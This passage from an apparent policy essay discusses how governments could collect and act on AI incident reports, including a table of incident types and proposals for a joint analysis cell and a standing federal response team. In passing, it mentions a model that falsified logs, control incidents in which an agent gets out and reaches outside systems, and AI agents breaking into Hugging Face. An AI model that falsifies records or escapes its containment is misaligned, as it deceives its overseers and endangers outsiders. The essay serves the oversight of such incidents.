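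Pearl (2026) argues instead, in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, that AI-driven compliance makes these inefficiencies less important to fix than ever. Frontier developers are well placed to test the idea, since their models could fill in 13 forms in minutes. But the forms would still require different information, which the agencies would still have to reconcile. Developers should also hesitate to let a model draft the official account of an incident in which that model falsified logs.

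### What is each report for?

Healey argues that attempts to harmonise reporting rules will fail until governments work out which actions and decisions they want the reports to lead to. Officials can then set the deadline and choose the questions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2023) similarly advises authorities to identify their purposes before they write a requirement, because different purposes need different amounts of detail.

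Applied to the three kinds of AI incident, the test might produce something like this:

| Incident | Decisions that depend on the report | Information needed first | Sensible timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Whom CISA should warn; where the FBI and NSA should look for the thieves | Server addresses, malware, transfer times, which model | Within hours, then updates |
| Misuse of a model | Which victims the FBI should notify; which accounts it should investigate | Targets, method, whether the attack is continuing | Within hours if it is continuing, otherwise within days |
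| Control incident | Whether outsiders are at risk; whether CAISSI should check other models for the same behaviour | What the agent reached, whether it has stopped, how it got out | Within hours if outsiders are at risk; a full account within weeks |

California's 15-day deadline is too long for any of the urgent decisions. It is reasonable for a regulator judging how a company behaved, but that regulator would need more than one "short and plain statement." The White House, by contrast, wants immediate notice of incidents ranging from jailbreaks to thefts, but it has not explained what an official would do right away with news of a jailbreak.

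Some reports serve a less urgent purpose on the institute's list, which is to identify trends by collecting data across many incidents. Near-misses are ideal for this because they need no emergency response, so an analyst can wait three months for a batch of them. The batch is useful only if every developer answers the same questions. A bill that the House science committee approved in June would help a little by requiring NIST to set up a voluntary programme to track AI flaws.

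Incidents can't always be sorted by type at first, because the people on the scene may not know the type. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell at first whether the AI agents that broke in belonged to a criminal, a foreign government or a developer. The first notice should therefore be the same for every kind of incident and include only what is affected, whether the incident is continuing and whom to call. More specific questions can follow once someone knows what happened.

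### Three proposed remedies

With a single intake point, developers would send one notice, and the recipient would pass it to every agency that needed it. The 2023 Homeland Security report recommended a model form and suggested that the government consider a single portal. AIS already distributes data automatically to many agencies, so this kind of relay is feasible, but AIS also shows that fast distribution does not make the contents useful. CISA is the obvious host because of its existing portal and its role as the emergency line, but it would need staff who could recognise a serious control incident. A single store of reports would also be an attractive target, so the portal should forward the most sensitive evidence without keeping it.

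In a **joint analysis cell**, specialists from CISA, the FBI, the NSA and CAISI would work on the same evidence together. This option has better support because the government has tried something similar. It formed Cyber Unified Coordination Groups for the SolarWinds break-ins and for attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers, and included private companies in the Exchange group. According to a January 2022 GAO review, agencies found that a central forum improved coordination and that working with companies made the response more efficient, but they also said that sharing information among themselves was often slow and difficult.

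Those groups dealt with hackers and dissolved when the emergencies were over. An AI cell would need to exist before an emergency, since its members would have to learn how developers train and monitor agents. CAISI's testing task force could supply the members. The cell would not need a new building or a new law, but each agency would have to give up some of a scarce specialist's time.

**A standing AI incident response team** would go to the developer, or work remotely with its engineers, to preserve evidence and reproduce the failure. The Trump administration proposed part of this in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, under which CAISI would work with industry so that incident response teams had AI expertise and suitable equipment, including portable "fly-away kits". Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up an AI security incident response team in 2023, though the team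 works mainly on flaws in AI systems and attacks on them.

METR and Redwood's analysis of the Hugging Face attack is the most relevant evidence that such a federal team could help, but the analysis depended on an invitation from OpenAI. Without a law giving it access, the federal team could also help only the developers that asked.

The government could begin by putting outside evaluators on call and giving some of them security clearances in advance. CISA already maintains clearances for people in the private sector, with 1,991 active in 2024, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General. Adding a few for specialists in AI agents would cost little and would give CISA someone to call outside working hours.
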